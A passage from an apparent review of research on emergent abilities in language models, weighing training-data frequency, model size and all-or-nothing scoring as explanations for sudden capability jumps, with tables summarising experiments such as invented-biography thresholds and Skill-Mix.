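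*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) keeps the model and the amount of text fixed and changes the corpus. Each model in the table has 3.36 billion parameters and was trained on 60 billion tokens from one of three web corpora. The table shows each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the science test from the previous section, and the mismatch, in bits, between word frequencies in its corpus and in the test. Fewer bits mean a closer match.

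| Training corpus | Misfit with the test's word frequencies (bits) | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7 |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2 |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8 |

All three corpora contain at least 99.98% of the words in the test, so the difference is in how often those words appear. The ranking supports the data explanation, but the sizes of the differences do not match it well. DCLM and C4 differ only slightly in fit but by more than nine points in accuracy, while FineWeb-Edu and DCLM differ more in fit but by less than four points in accuracy. The corpora must also differ in other ways that matter, such as the quality of the writing.

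The most useful newer study for forecasting puts size and frequency into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. Their main analysis covers 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They fitted

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

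where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across four model families, and size and topic frequency account for 74% to 94% within single families.

Because the two terms add together, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. The S-shaped curve also means that quality stays near zero at first and then climbs more steeply, which could look like a jump to someone who tested only a few model sizes. But S counts the works listed in OpenAlex, a research database, not how often any reference appears in the training data. A topic with more works also gives a model more real references to choose from.

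### How sudden learning can hide in a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory of how a model can learn single skills abruptly while its pretraining loss falls smoothly. They suppose that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the quanta that reduce the loss most first. In the simplest version of the theory, these are the quanta that are useful most often.

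If the frequencies follow a power law, the skill in place k on the list is useful for a share of the training examples equal to

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the loss is b on examples whose skill the model lacks and a on examples whose skill it has. After a model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is about

L(n) = a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

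This is a smooth power law, although every step along it is a sudden gain in one skill.

Suppose α is 1, the loss is 1 on examples whose skill is missing and 0 on the others, and a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill. The share of examples in which skill k is useful is then about 0.61/k². Skill 50 is useful in roughly one example out of 4,100, so the model needs about 411,000 training examples to learn it.

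| Training examples | Skills learned | Average loss | Score on a test of skill 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.0809 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 24 | 0.0248 | 0% |
| 400,000 | 49 | 0.0123 | 0% |
| 420,000 | 50 | 0.0120 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0.0078 | 100% |

The score rises from zero to perfect while the average loss falls by only about 0.0002. A forecaster who knew how often skill 50 appears in the data and how many examples are needed to learn it could still have predicted the jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting capabilities this way.

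The same jump can come from model size. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, a model with room for 49 skills will never learn skill 50, but a slightly larger one will.

The theory also explains why only some tests show jumps. Scores rise sharply on a test that depends on one skill, or on several that are about equally common in the training data, and gradually on a test whose skills vary widely in frequency.

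Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test the mechanism, with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. Each subtask is to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones is odd or even. Small neural networks learned the subtasks abruptly, in roughly the order of their frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in real language models. When the researchers tracked the loss of Pythia models on individual tokens, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once. They also concede that learning might be gradual, and that some of the sudden improvements could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

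Later work supports parts of the theory and revises others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that broke down language models' loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which some skills start to develop when others are complete.

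The original theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits, and whichever runs out first determines how many skills a model learns. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, larger models learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) modifies the theory so that the number of skills depends jointly on model size and the amount of unique data. In this version, repeating the same corpus adds no new rare skills because it provides no new examples.

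### Invented biographies in web text

The strongest evidence that rarity can produce a jump comes from biographies that Gu and colleagues invented, since no model could have learned those facts elsewhere. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were reordered and reworded so that the model could not rely on copying one fixed passage. To test a fact, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only exact matches as correct.

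The researchers mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models with the same design as Pythia. In one set of runs, they trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for each mixture. The exposures follow from the researchers' statement that when biographies make up 10% of the mixture, the model passes through them about 100 times.

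| Biographies' share of the training text | Exposures per biography (approximate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

A share of 30% sounds large, but with 320,000 people to cover, each biography makes up only about one millionth of the text.

The failure after 3,000 exposures, mentioned in the first section, is evidence that the models with lower shares did not just need more time. It came from extending the run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, whereas the same model at a 40% share had learned two fifths of the facts from about 400 exposures. A model with 410 million parameters also learned almost nothing at a 20% share after about 200 exposures in an extended run.

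So the share of the training text mattered more than the number of exposures, and a model below the threshold may gain almost nothing from training longer on the same mixture.

As the share fell from 80% to about 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion, so halving the share doubled the steps. Below that, the number grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted.

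Increasing model size produced the same kind of jump. With the biographies' share of the training data held fixed, small models recalled almost nothing, and accuracy climbed above 60% once the models passed a certain size. That size was smaller when the share was larger. The jumps also appeared in validation loss, a continuous measure of how well a model predicts text it has not trained on, so marking answers as right or wrong cannot be the whole cause.

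In another experiment, the models had to learn a skill rather than facts: calculating the slope of a line through two points, with coordinates from 0 to 99. Accuracy again jumped with both model size and the share of relevant text. One model trained on fewer than 3.5 million of the roughly 99 million possible problems and still solved 60% of the test problems, so it must have learned a procedure.

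Another task was to find the largest of 30 numbers. A model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01% of its training text. So a very small share of the training text can be enough when every example follows the same simple rule.

### The threshold frequency

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by supposing that a model has limited capacity and, after thorough training, uses it in whatever way lowers the average loss most. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items worth most for their weight.

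Let M be the model's capacity, measured in bits, and let f be the frequency of a fact in the whole training mixture. One bit spent on storing the fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by f. The same bit could go toward predicting ordinary web text. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law,

L(M) = C + A × M^−α

then one more bit lowers it by the slope of this curve, which is αA × M^−(α+1). Storing the fact is worthwhile only if it saves more:

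f > αA × M^−(α+1)

This leaves out a factor that is close to 1 when the facts are a small part of the mixture. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to M^−(α+1).

A small model that has not yet learned common grammar gains more from learning it than from storing the birthplace of someone mentioned once in a million tokens. A large model has already learned the grammar and gains less from what remains to be learned from web text, so the birthplace becomes worth storing. Extra training does not change this comparison, because the fact and the web text each keep the same share of the training data. The jump is sharp because all the invented biographies are equally common and become worth storing at the same point.

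The researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. They then trained models of several sizes on a mixture in which biographies made up 1% of the text. For each model, they set the threshold at the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. From the loss on web text, they estimated α at about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283.

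That is reasonably close, but it is a weak test of the derivation because the simplest guess does almost as well. If a model twice as large can learn facts half as common, the exponent is exactly 1, which differs from the measured value by 0.152. The theory's prediction differs by 0.131. The experiment is much better evidence that the threshold falls steeply with model size than that the derivation correctly explains why.

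If frequency is what matters, discarding some of the biographies should also raise accuracy, because each remaining one then takes up more of the text. This prediction is harder to get right by guessing. Gu and colleagues tested it with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies, almost none of which it had learned. Accuracy rose to 23.5% when they kept a random quarter of the biographies and to 39.8% when they kept 56.25%. It fell back to almost zero when they kept 62.5%, although each biography was only 10% rarer than at 56.25%.

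They got similar results with real biographies from Wikipedia. Keeping the model size fixed and the biographies at 10% of the training text, they added short lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, which packs more facts into the same number of tokens. The model learned four times as many facts when these lines amounted to 10% of the original biographies' length, and 20 times as many at 30%.

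### Trading frequency against size

The threshold formula relates a model's size to how rare a fact can be in its training data and still be learned. A model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer with the measured exponent (10^1.152), or 19 times rarer with the predicted one (10^1.283). If a model with 1 billion parameters can barely learn a fact that makes up one millionth of its training text, a model with 10 billion could learn one that makes up between one part in 14 million and one part in 19 million.

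Making a fact ten times as common has the same effect on whether a model can learn it as making the model six to seven times larger. For facts near the threshold, the tenfold increase in hazardous text imagined in the first section could therefore have the same effect as making the model several times larger.

A jump at a certain model size may therefore mark only the size at which a model can learn from the amount of relevant material in one particular training mixture. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic could be an example, but nobody varied the frequency of arithmetic problems in the training data to find out.

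The increase in frequency needed to match the effect of a larger model is uncertain outside these experiments. In three of the four model families that Smith and colleagues studied, making a model ten times larger raised the quality of its references by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten times as many works on a topic raised it by only about 0.08. At those rates, matching a tenfold increase in size takes several hundred times as many works, compared with 14 to 19 times in Gu and colleagues' calculation.

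Much of this discrepancy probably comes from how frequency is measured. A field that publishes ten times as many papers mostly adds new papers to remember and does not mention each old one ten times as often. But the theories also differ. Smith and colleagues suggest that facts interfere with one another inside a model, and that the model recalls a fact only if that fact's signal stands out from the noise. The constants in their account cannot be determined from their data, but the simplest choice implies a threshold proportional to P^−0.5, so that a model ten times larger could learn facts only about three times rarer.

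### How far the threshold result extends

Gu and colleagues mostly used models with 410 million parameters or fewer. They also found the jump in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained those on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, and used far fewer biographies. Training one 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens took 256 hours of processor time on A100 chips, so the researchers repeated only some experiments with different random starting values.

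To look for the threshold in full-sized models, the researchers tested three open model families, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. They could not count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used the monthly page views of the matching Wikipedia articles instead. The minimum popularity a fact needed for a model to recall it generally fell as a power law with model size, but at a different rate in each family. Page views may not match how often a fact appears in web text, so this result supports the general pattern but not the exact exponent.

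The invented biographies are also unusually uniform. Each has the same five kinds of fact, and in most of the experiments all the biographies are equally common. Real collections such as Wikipedia contain facts and ideas that vary widely in difficulty and frequency. Gu and colleagues expect that a test covering such a collection may show no clear jump, even if each item has a threshold.

Rare content is a poor explanation for the sharp rise on MMLU, which covers many subjects. If rarity were the main cause, models should learn the subjects at many different sizes, and the total score should rise gradually. An unfamiliar format explains the jump better because it affects every question at once. Rarity is a more plausible cause of jumps on narrow tests, where all the questions depend on the same procedure or on facts that appear about equally often in the training data. Gu and colleagues warn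 that small models' poor results on such a narrow domain may be little help in predicting how larger models will perform.

Dong (2026) offers a rival to the capacity explanation that also predicts a threshold, but for a different reason. *The Kinetics of Training* argues that a skill needs several parts of the network to line up at the same time, and that having all but one in place gives almost no benefit. Training produces these alignments by chance. Relevant examples make them more likely to form and last, while training on other text tends to undo partial progress. Below a certain share of relevant examples, partial progress never lasts long enough for all the parts to line up.

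Dong tested this in models with up to 410 million parameters, using the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. The models learned the skill in all 10 runs above the critical share and in none of the 12 below it.

The two accounts differ on timing. Under the capacity account, it should not matter when the relevant material arrives, as long as its share is high enough and training continues. In Dong's experiments, models that had trained longer on ordinary text took longer to learn the skill afterward, and past a certain point they never learned it. Resetting one part of the network's attention mechanism, which controls what earlier text the model draws on, restored the ability to learn in all six runs.

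If the same happened in large models, adding rare material in mid-training would sometimes come too late. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that it is not always too late, at least for facts. They also added biographies to the training data of partly trained Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, starting after 100,000 steps, and the models could still learn them.

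## The case that model scale matters in its own right

The experiments with invented biographies also support the rival view that model scale matters in its own right, because larger models learned facts that smaller ones missed when trained on the same mixture of text.

The case for scale rests on the claims that capability thresholds remain when only the model grows and the training data stays the same, and that some procedures need more layers or parameters than a small model has. If both are right, better data can't always make up for a small model, and forecasters have good reason to track compute.

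### Thresholds on a fixed corpus

Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an early example. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be why. But as Wei and colleagues point out, PaLM has the same kind of design, and its score jumped between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. PaLM models of every size were trained on the same number of training examples, so the largest did not get more relevant text than the others.

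Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on one corpus of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokenizer. Three models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. Another 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They gave the models 12 tests and plotted the scores against pretraining loss rather than size or compute.

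On eight tests, scores rose steadily as pretraining loss fell. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. On these, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have.

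Question format alone does not easily explain these results. GSM8K has no lettered options, yet its scores began to rise at about the same loss as MMLU's. RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice exam questions and worked examples much as MMLU does, but its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies a passage to read and MMLU requires broad knowledge. However, they did not give the models equal practice before testing them, so unfamiliarity may still partly explain why MMLU scores stayed flat at first.

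### Why loss isolates neither size nor data

Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss, which counts against the idea that size does anything beyond lowering the loss. A smaller model trained for longer can match a larger one, at least at losses both can reach.

Du and colleagues also convert the loss threshold into a size threshold. For a fixed number of training tokens, they use the formula

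L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A model then gets below a loss of η only if

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This holds only for that number of tokens, so it is not a law about size alone. With more tokens, the loss is lower at every size, so a smaller model can pass the threshold.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote constants for the general loss formula from the Chinchilla study of compute-optimal training:

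L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Those constants come from a different corpus, so the table only illustrates how size and data trade off. It shows the amount of text that models of three sizes need to reach a loss of 2.2.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Exposures to an item that occurs once per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 374 billion | 374 |
| 10 billion | 45 billion | 45 |
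| 100 billion | 23 billion | 23 |

All three models have the same loss, but the smallest has seen the item 16 times as often as the largest. If an ability appeared in all three at this loss, nobody could tell from the loss whether size or exposure was responsible. However, the formula implies that a model with fewer than about 220 million parameters could not reach a loss of 2.2 with any amount of text from the same source.

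A different source of text could change the result. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, and *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem is not only one of units. The study used more than 6,000 saved versions of models to compare loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the pretraining corpus substantially shifted the relationship between the two losses, while model size barely affected it and even switching to a very different type of network had little effect.

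Two models that predict the same general text equally well may still score differently on a test if they were trained on different data. A loss threshold such as 2.2 is useful for forecasting the next model trained on the same data, but it does not apply to another developer's model.

### Procedures that need capacity

Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a task needs may be proportional to its number of reasoning steps. Layers are the stages through which a network processes its input. Yao, Du and colleagues tested this idea in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), using the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers. They trained models on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The questions linked two, three or four facts, and the model had to answer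 without writing out the steps.

A model that had learned the four-step questions worked through the chain of people layer by layer. The researchers found this by replacing the model's internal activity at one layer with activity from a different question. Changing the first person in the chain mattered mostly in the first layer, changing the second mattered in the second and third, and so on.

The researchers also proved a lower bound on the number of layers. For a chain of k steps,

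layers ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits of precision in the model's calculations, d is the width of each layer and H is the number of attention heads, the parallel units that pick out relevant earlier text. The proof covers the hardest sets of relations and assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question.

This constraint is much weaker than it sounds. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million steps. The proof shows that capacity must eventually grow with chain length, but it can't explain why an existing model fails at four steps. A model can also reduce the depth it needs by writing out its intermediate steps.

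In these experiments, the number of training examples limited the model more than its size did. In the larger of the two datasets, the model learned two-step questions from 20,000 examples but needed 200,000 for three steps and 2 million for four. At the same model size, accuracy on new questions jumped from 6.3% with 1 million four-step examples to 100% with 2 million. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, still needed far more data for questions with more steps.

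Even the number of examples needed depended on how the model was trained. When the researchers started with two-step questions and added longer ones in stages, 100,000 four-step examples, a twentieth of the original number, were enough. Mixing in the same easier questions from the beginning helped much less.

### An ability with both kinds of threshold

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, reported both a data threshold and a size threshold for the ability to compare entities. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the pretraining text of the OLMo-2 models, so a model that picks the more frequent name will answer France. A model that always picks the first name in the question will also answer France. To answer Brazil reliably,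 a model has to use some information about the countries' areas.

The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and checked which method best predicted the model's answers at different points in training. Models first favored the name they had seen more often, then the name in a particular position in the question, and only later, if at all, used the correct procedure.

In the controlled part of the study, every model had 163 million parameters and was trained on two passes through about a billion tokens. The researchers varied the share of this text made up of sentences stating a correct comparison. When the share was zero or 0.01%, the models never progressed beyond favoring a position. At 0.1%, or about a million tokens, they learned the correct procedure about a third of the way through training. At 1%, they learned it much earlier.

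To check for memorization, the researchers did another run at 1% and left a fifth of the country pairs out of the training sentences. The correct procedure emerged about as strongly on the missing pairs. The model had therefore learned something general, although it could have been a ranking of countries pieced together from other comparisons rather than their actual areas.

The OLMo-2 models were trained on natural text with no added comparisons. The table shows their results on country area at the last checkpoint the researchers used. Guessing would score 50%.

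| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy | When the correct procedure appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 trillion | 60.9% | never |
| 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 64.7% | never |
| 13 billion | 5.0 trillion | 74.4% | about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 5.0 trillion | 84.5% | about 400 billion tokens |

The two smaller models can score above 50% without comparing areas, because countries that people write about more also tend to be larger.

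The 7-billion-parameter model did not learn the correct procedure, although it saw almost ten times as much text as the 32-billion-parameter model had seen when it began to use that procedure. This is strong evidence for an effect of size, because extra exposures cannot explain the larger model's success.

But the ability does not require 13 billion parameters. A controlled model with 163 million parameters learned a comparison when suitable sentences made up 0.1% of its training text, while a model 43 times larger did not learn it from natural text. The 13-billion figure is better understood as the size at which OLMo-2 could learn from the few comparisons in its corpus. This fits the idea that larger models can learn from examples that make up a smaller share of their training text.

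This argument has two gaps. The added sentences had the same wording as the test, so they taught the question format along with the comparison. Nobody varied the data for the OLMo-2 models, so Chan and colleagues say they cannot show that data has the same causal role at that scale.

### Combinations too numerous to appear in any corpus

The data explanation accounts less well for abilities that combine several skills. Arora and Goyal treat each passage of text as requiring a random set of skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to and knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. They assume that a model's mistakes in understanding passages closely track its avoidable loss, the part that a perfect model would not have. Under this assumption, a model with half the avoidable loss of another can combine twice as many skills equally well. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the avoidable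 loss takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model becomes competent at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, it should be competent with most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets. Even if every token began a passage with a new set, the corpus would contain fewer than one in a hundred trillion of them. The model therefore can't be learning most of these combinations by seeing them in training.

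The theory assumes the smooth fall in loss and does not explain how training achieves it. It also describes gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal consider the usual pattern, so it gives little reason to expect a sudden jump.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Skill-Mix*. They picked a topic and a set of skills at random, drawing the skills from a list of 101, and asked models for a few sentences on the topic that used all the skills. One task was to write about sewing using a metaphor, a red herring and a simple logical deduction. The table shows how often the best of a model's three attempts earned full marks from GPT-4, which graded them.

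| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% |

Only the LLaMA-2 models share the same training data, and going from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters made little difference to how often they got full marks. The big gap is between LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, which differ in much more than size.

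GPT-4 seems to have produced new combinations. On a stricter version of the test, it earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill tasks. Yu and colleagues estimated that a large open corpus would contain at most 7% of those combinations of skills and topic, which means more than a third of GPT-4's successes were new. They used that corpus as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data and assumed that skills occur independently.

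Defenders of the data explanation can reply that the component skills still vary in frequency, even if most combinations never occur. Arora and Goyal's own theory implies that combinations of frequent skills emerge sooner. Yu and colleagues found some support for this when they removed the 17 most common skills from the test. GPT-4's success rate fell from 24% to 12% with five skills, but did not fall with two, three or four.

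A model can also learn from examples how to combine skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4. Some texts showed a single skill, and the rest combined two or three literary or rhetorical skills. Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate at combining three skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, from 4% to 37%.

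Most of the gain in combining those other skills came from examples that combined different ones. The fine-tuning texts had also shown each of those other skills on its own, which might have made the model better at each, but fine-tuning on the single-skill texts alone raised the rate only to 5%.

When tested on all the skills, the fine-tuned model combined three at once 33% of the time, compared with 1% for the 70-billion-parameter version that Yu and colleagues had tested under strict marking. In this test, a small amount of the right data helped more than a fivefold increase in size. The skill-combination argument therefore rules out an explanation that counts only examples resembling the test question, but it doesn't rule out one based on how often a model sees the component skills and how often it sees skills combined.

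### Whether compute can replace data selection

If large models can learn from rarer material, developers with enough compute may not need to select their data carefully. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The longer runs repeated the same text many times.

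Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text best when they trained on the unfiltered sample. A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of doing so after 100 billion tokens. Large enough models even benefited from additional web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

This shows that size changes what a model can extract from poor data, but not that large models don't need good data, since the unfiltered sample includes everything in the filtered versions and much more. The main measure was average loss on three collections of general and educational text, which reveals little about any one rare skill.

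Using more compute in place of data selection would also require far larger training runs than today's. Mohri and colleagues project that training on a full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Their experiments used no mid-training or other changes to the data mixture during training, so the figure may not apply to how developers now train models.

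### What an experiment must hold fixed

Making a model larger usually changes something else too. The table shows how the number of exposures to each item changes when a model becomes ten times larger, depending on what the researchers hold constant.

| Kept constant | Exposures to each item |
|---|---|
| Training compute | one tenth as many |
| Pretraining loss | about one eighth as many, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters in the earlier example |
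| Training tokens per parameter | ten times as many |
| Training tokens and data mixture | the same number |

Only the last option isolates size. To isolate data, researchers have to keep the model and the number of tokens the same while changing the share of relevant text. They also need to separate the effect of that share from the effect of the number of exposures, for example by halving the share and doubling the length of training.

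Every model should get the same practice with the question format, because a model that has the ability being tested may still fail if the format is unfamiliar. Researchers also need to do several runs with different random starting values and train small models long enough to tell slow learning from an inability to learn.

Studies by Gu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues varied model size and data frequency separately, using invented facts and tasks. A similar experiment is missing for entity comparison. It would involve adding comparison sentences, in varied wording, to the training data of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and gradually raising the share of those sentences. If the smaller models learned to compare entities once the share was high enough, scarcity would explain why they failed on natural text. If some models still failed at every share, however long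 they trained, that would be evidence of a limit that only greater size can remove.

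## The case that jumps come from scoring, prompting or chance

A jump can appear even when the relevant training data is plentiful and there is no threshold in model size. The scoring method can make steady progress look like a sudden rise, and examples in the prompt can supply what looks like a new ability. A jump between two model sizes may also be partly luck, because training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce different results.

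### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known argument about scoring comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the smooth fall in loss. Suppose a model's loss per token depends on its number of parameters N as

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. That probability is therefore p = e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly as N grows. If a correct answer is n tokens long, errors on different tokens are independent, and the evaluator accepts only a perfect answer, the probabilities multiply:

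score = p × p × ... × p = p^n

The table works this out for an answer of 10 tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | All-or-nothing score (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.98 | 81.7% | 0.2 |

When accuracy on single tokens (p) rises from 0.8 to 0.98, an increase of less than a quarter, the score rises almost eightfold. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten.

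Multiple-choice marking can create a jump even when the answer is a single letter. If a question has two options and the model raises the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51%, its mark goes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many token changes would correct them, performance improved smoothly. On a larger set of questions, even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

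"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that supplied many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. Chance may have contributed too, since BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring measures and about 10 model families, and some of those tens of thousands of combinations would show a jump by accident.

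Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They also acknowledge that p^n is only an approximation, because errors on different tokens are not independent.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives −log(score) = n × loss, which should be a better quantity to forecast because it falls smoothly whenever the loss does. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI forecast a similar measure before it released GPT-4. Using models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on a set of programming problems, although results on individual problems did not always improve steadily.

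### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Scoring cannot explain every jump, because some remain under a continuous score. Du and colleagues rescored their saved models on MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). Both measures still began to improve sharply once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The sharp rise that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with lettered options also remained under the Brier score, and Gu and colleagues saw jumps in validation loss, which is also continuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

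The Brier score can also hide a jump. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% gets a better (lower) score of 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the threshold and warn that this may not mean the model is getting better at the task. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability is developing gradually.

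A continuous score is not enough to make results predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The share fell to about 40% when they compared that probability with those of the other listed options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference.

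Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the correct one. If the correct answer's probability rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong answer's rises from 1% to 5%, the model has become better at predicting the correct text but now gets the question wrong.

### When users need every step to be right

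For many purposes, only the all-or-nothing score matters. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning often takes many steps, and a single mistake can ruin the result, as it could for someone using a model to break into a computer system.

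Forecasting success on each step would help only if the forecast were very accurate. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get each step right between 92% and 98% of the time. The chance of success would then be between 43% and 82% for a 10-step task, and between 1.5% and 36% for a 50-step task. Also, nobody may know how to divide the task into steps before a model has solved it.

Scoring and scarce data can also combine to produce a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model succeeds 98% of the time on each of nine, but only 10% of the time on the other, which depends on something rare in its training data. It completes the whole task about 8% of the time. If a developer adds enough data to raise the rare step to 98%, the task success rate rises to about 82%. All-or-nothing marking makes the rise look larger, but the added data causes it. Testing the steps separately would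 show which one limits the model's success rate.

### Measuring models that score zero

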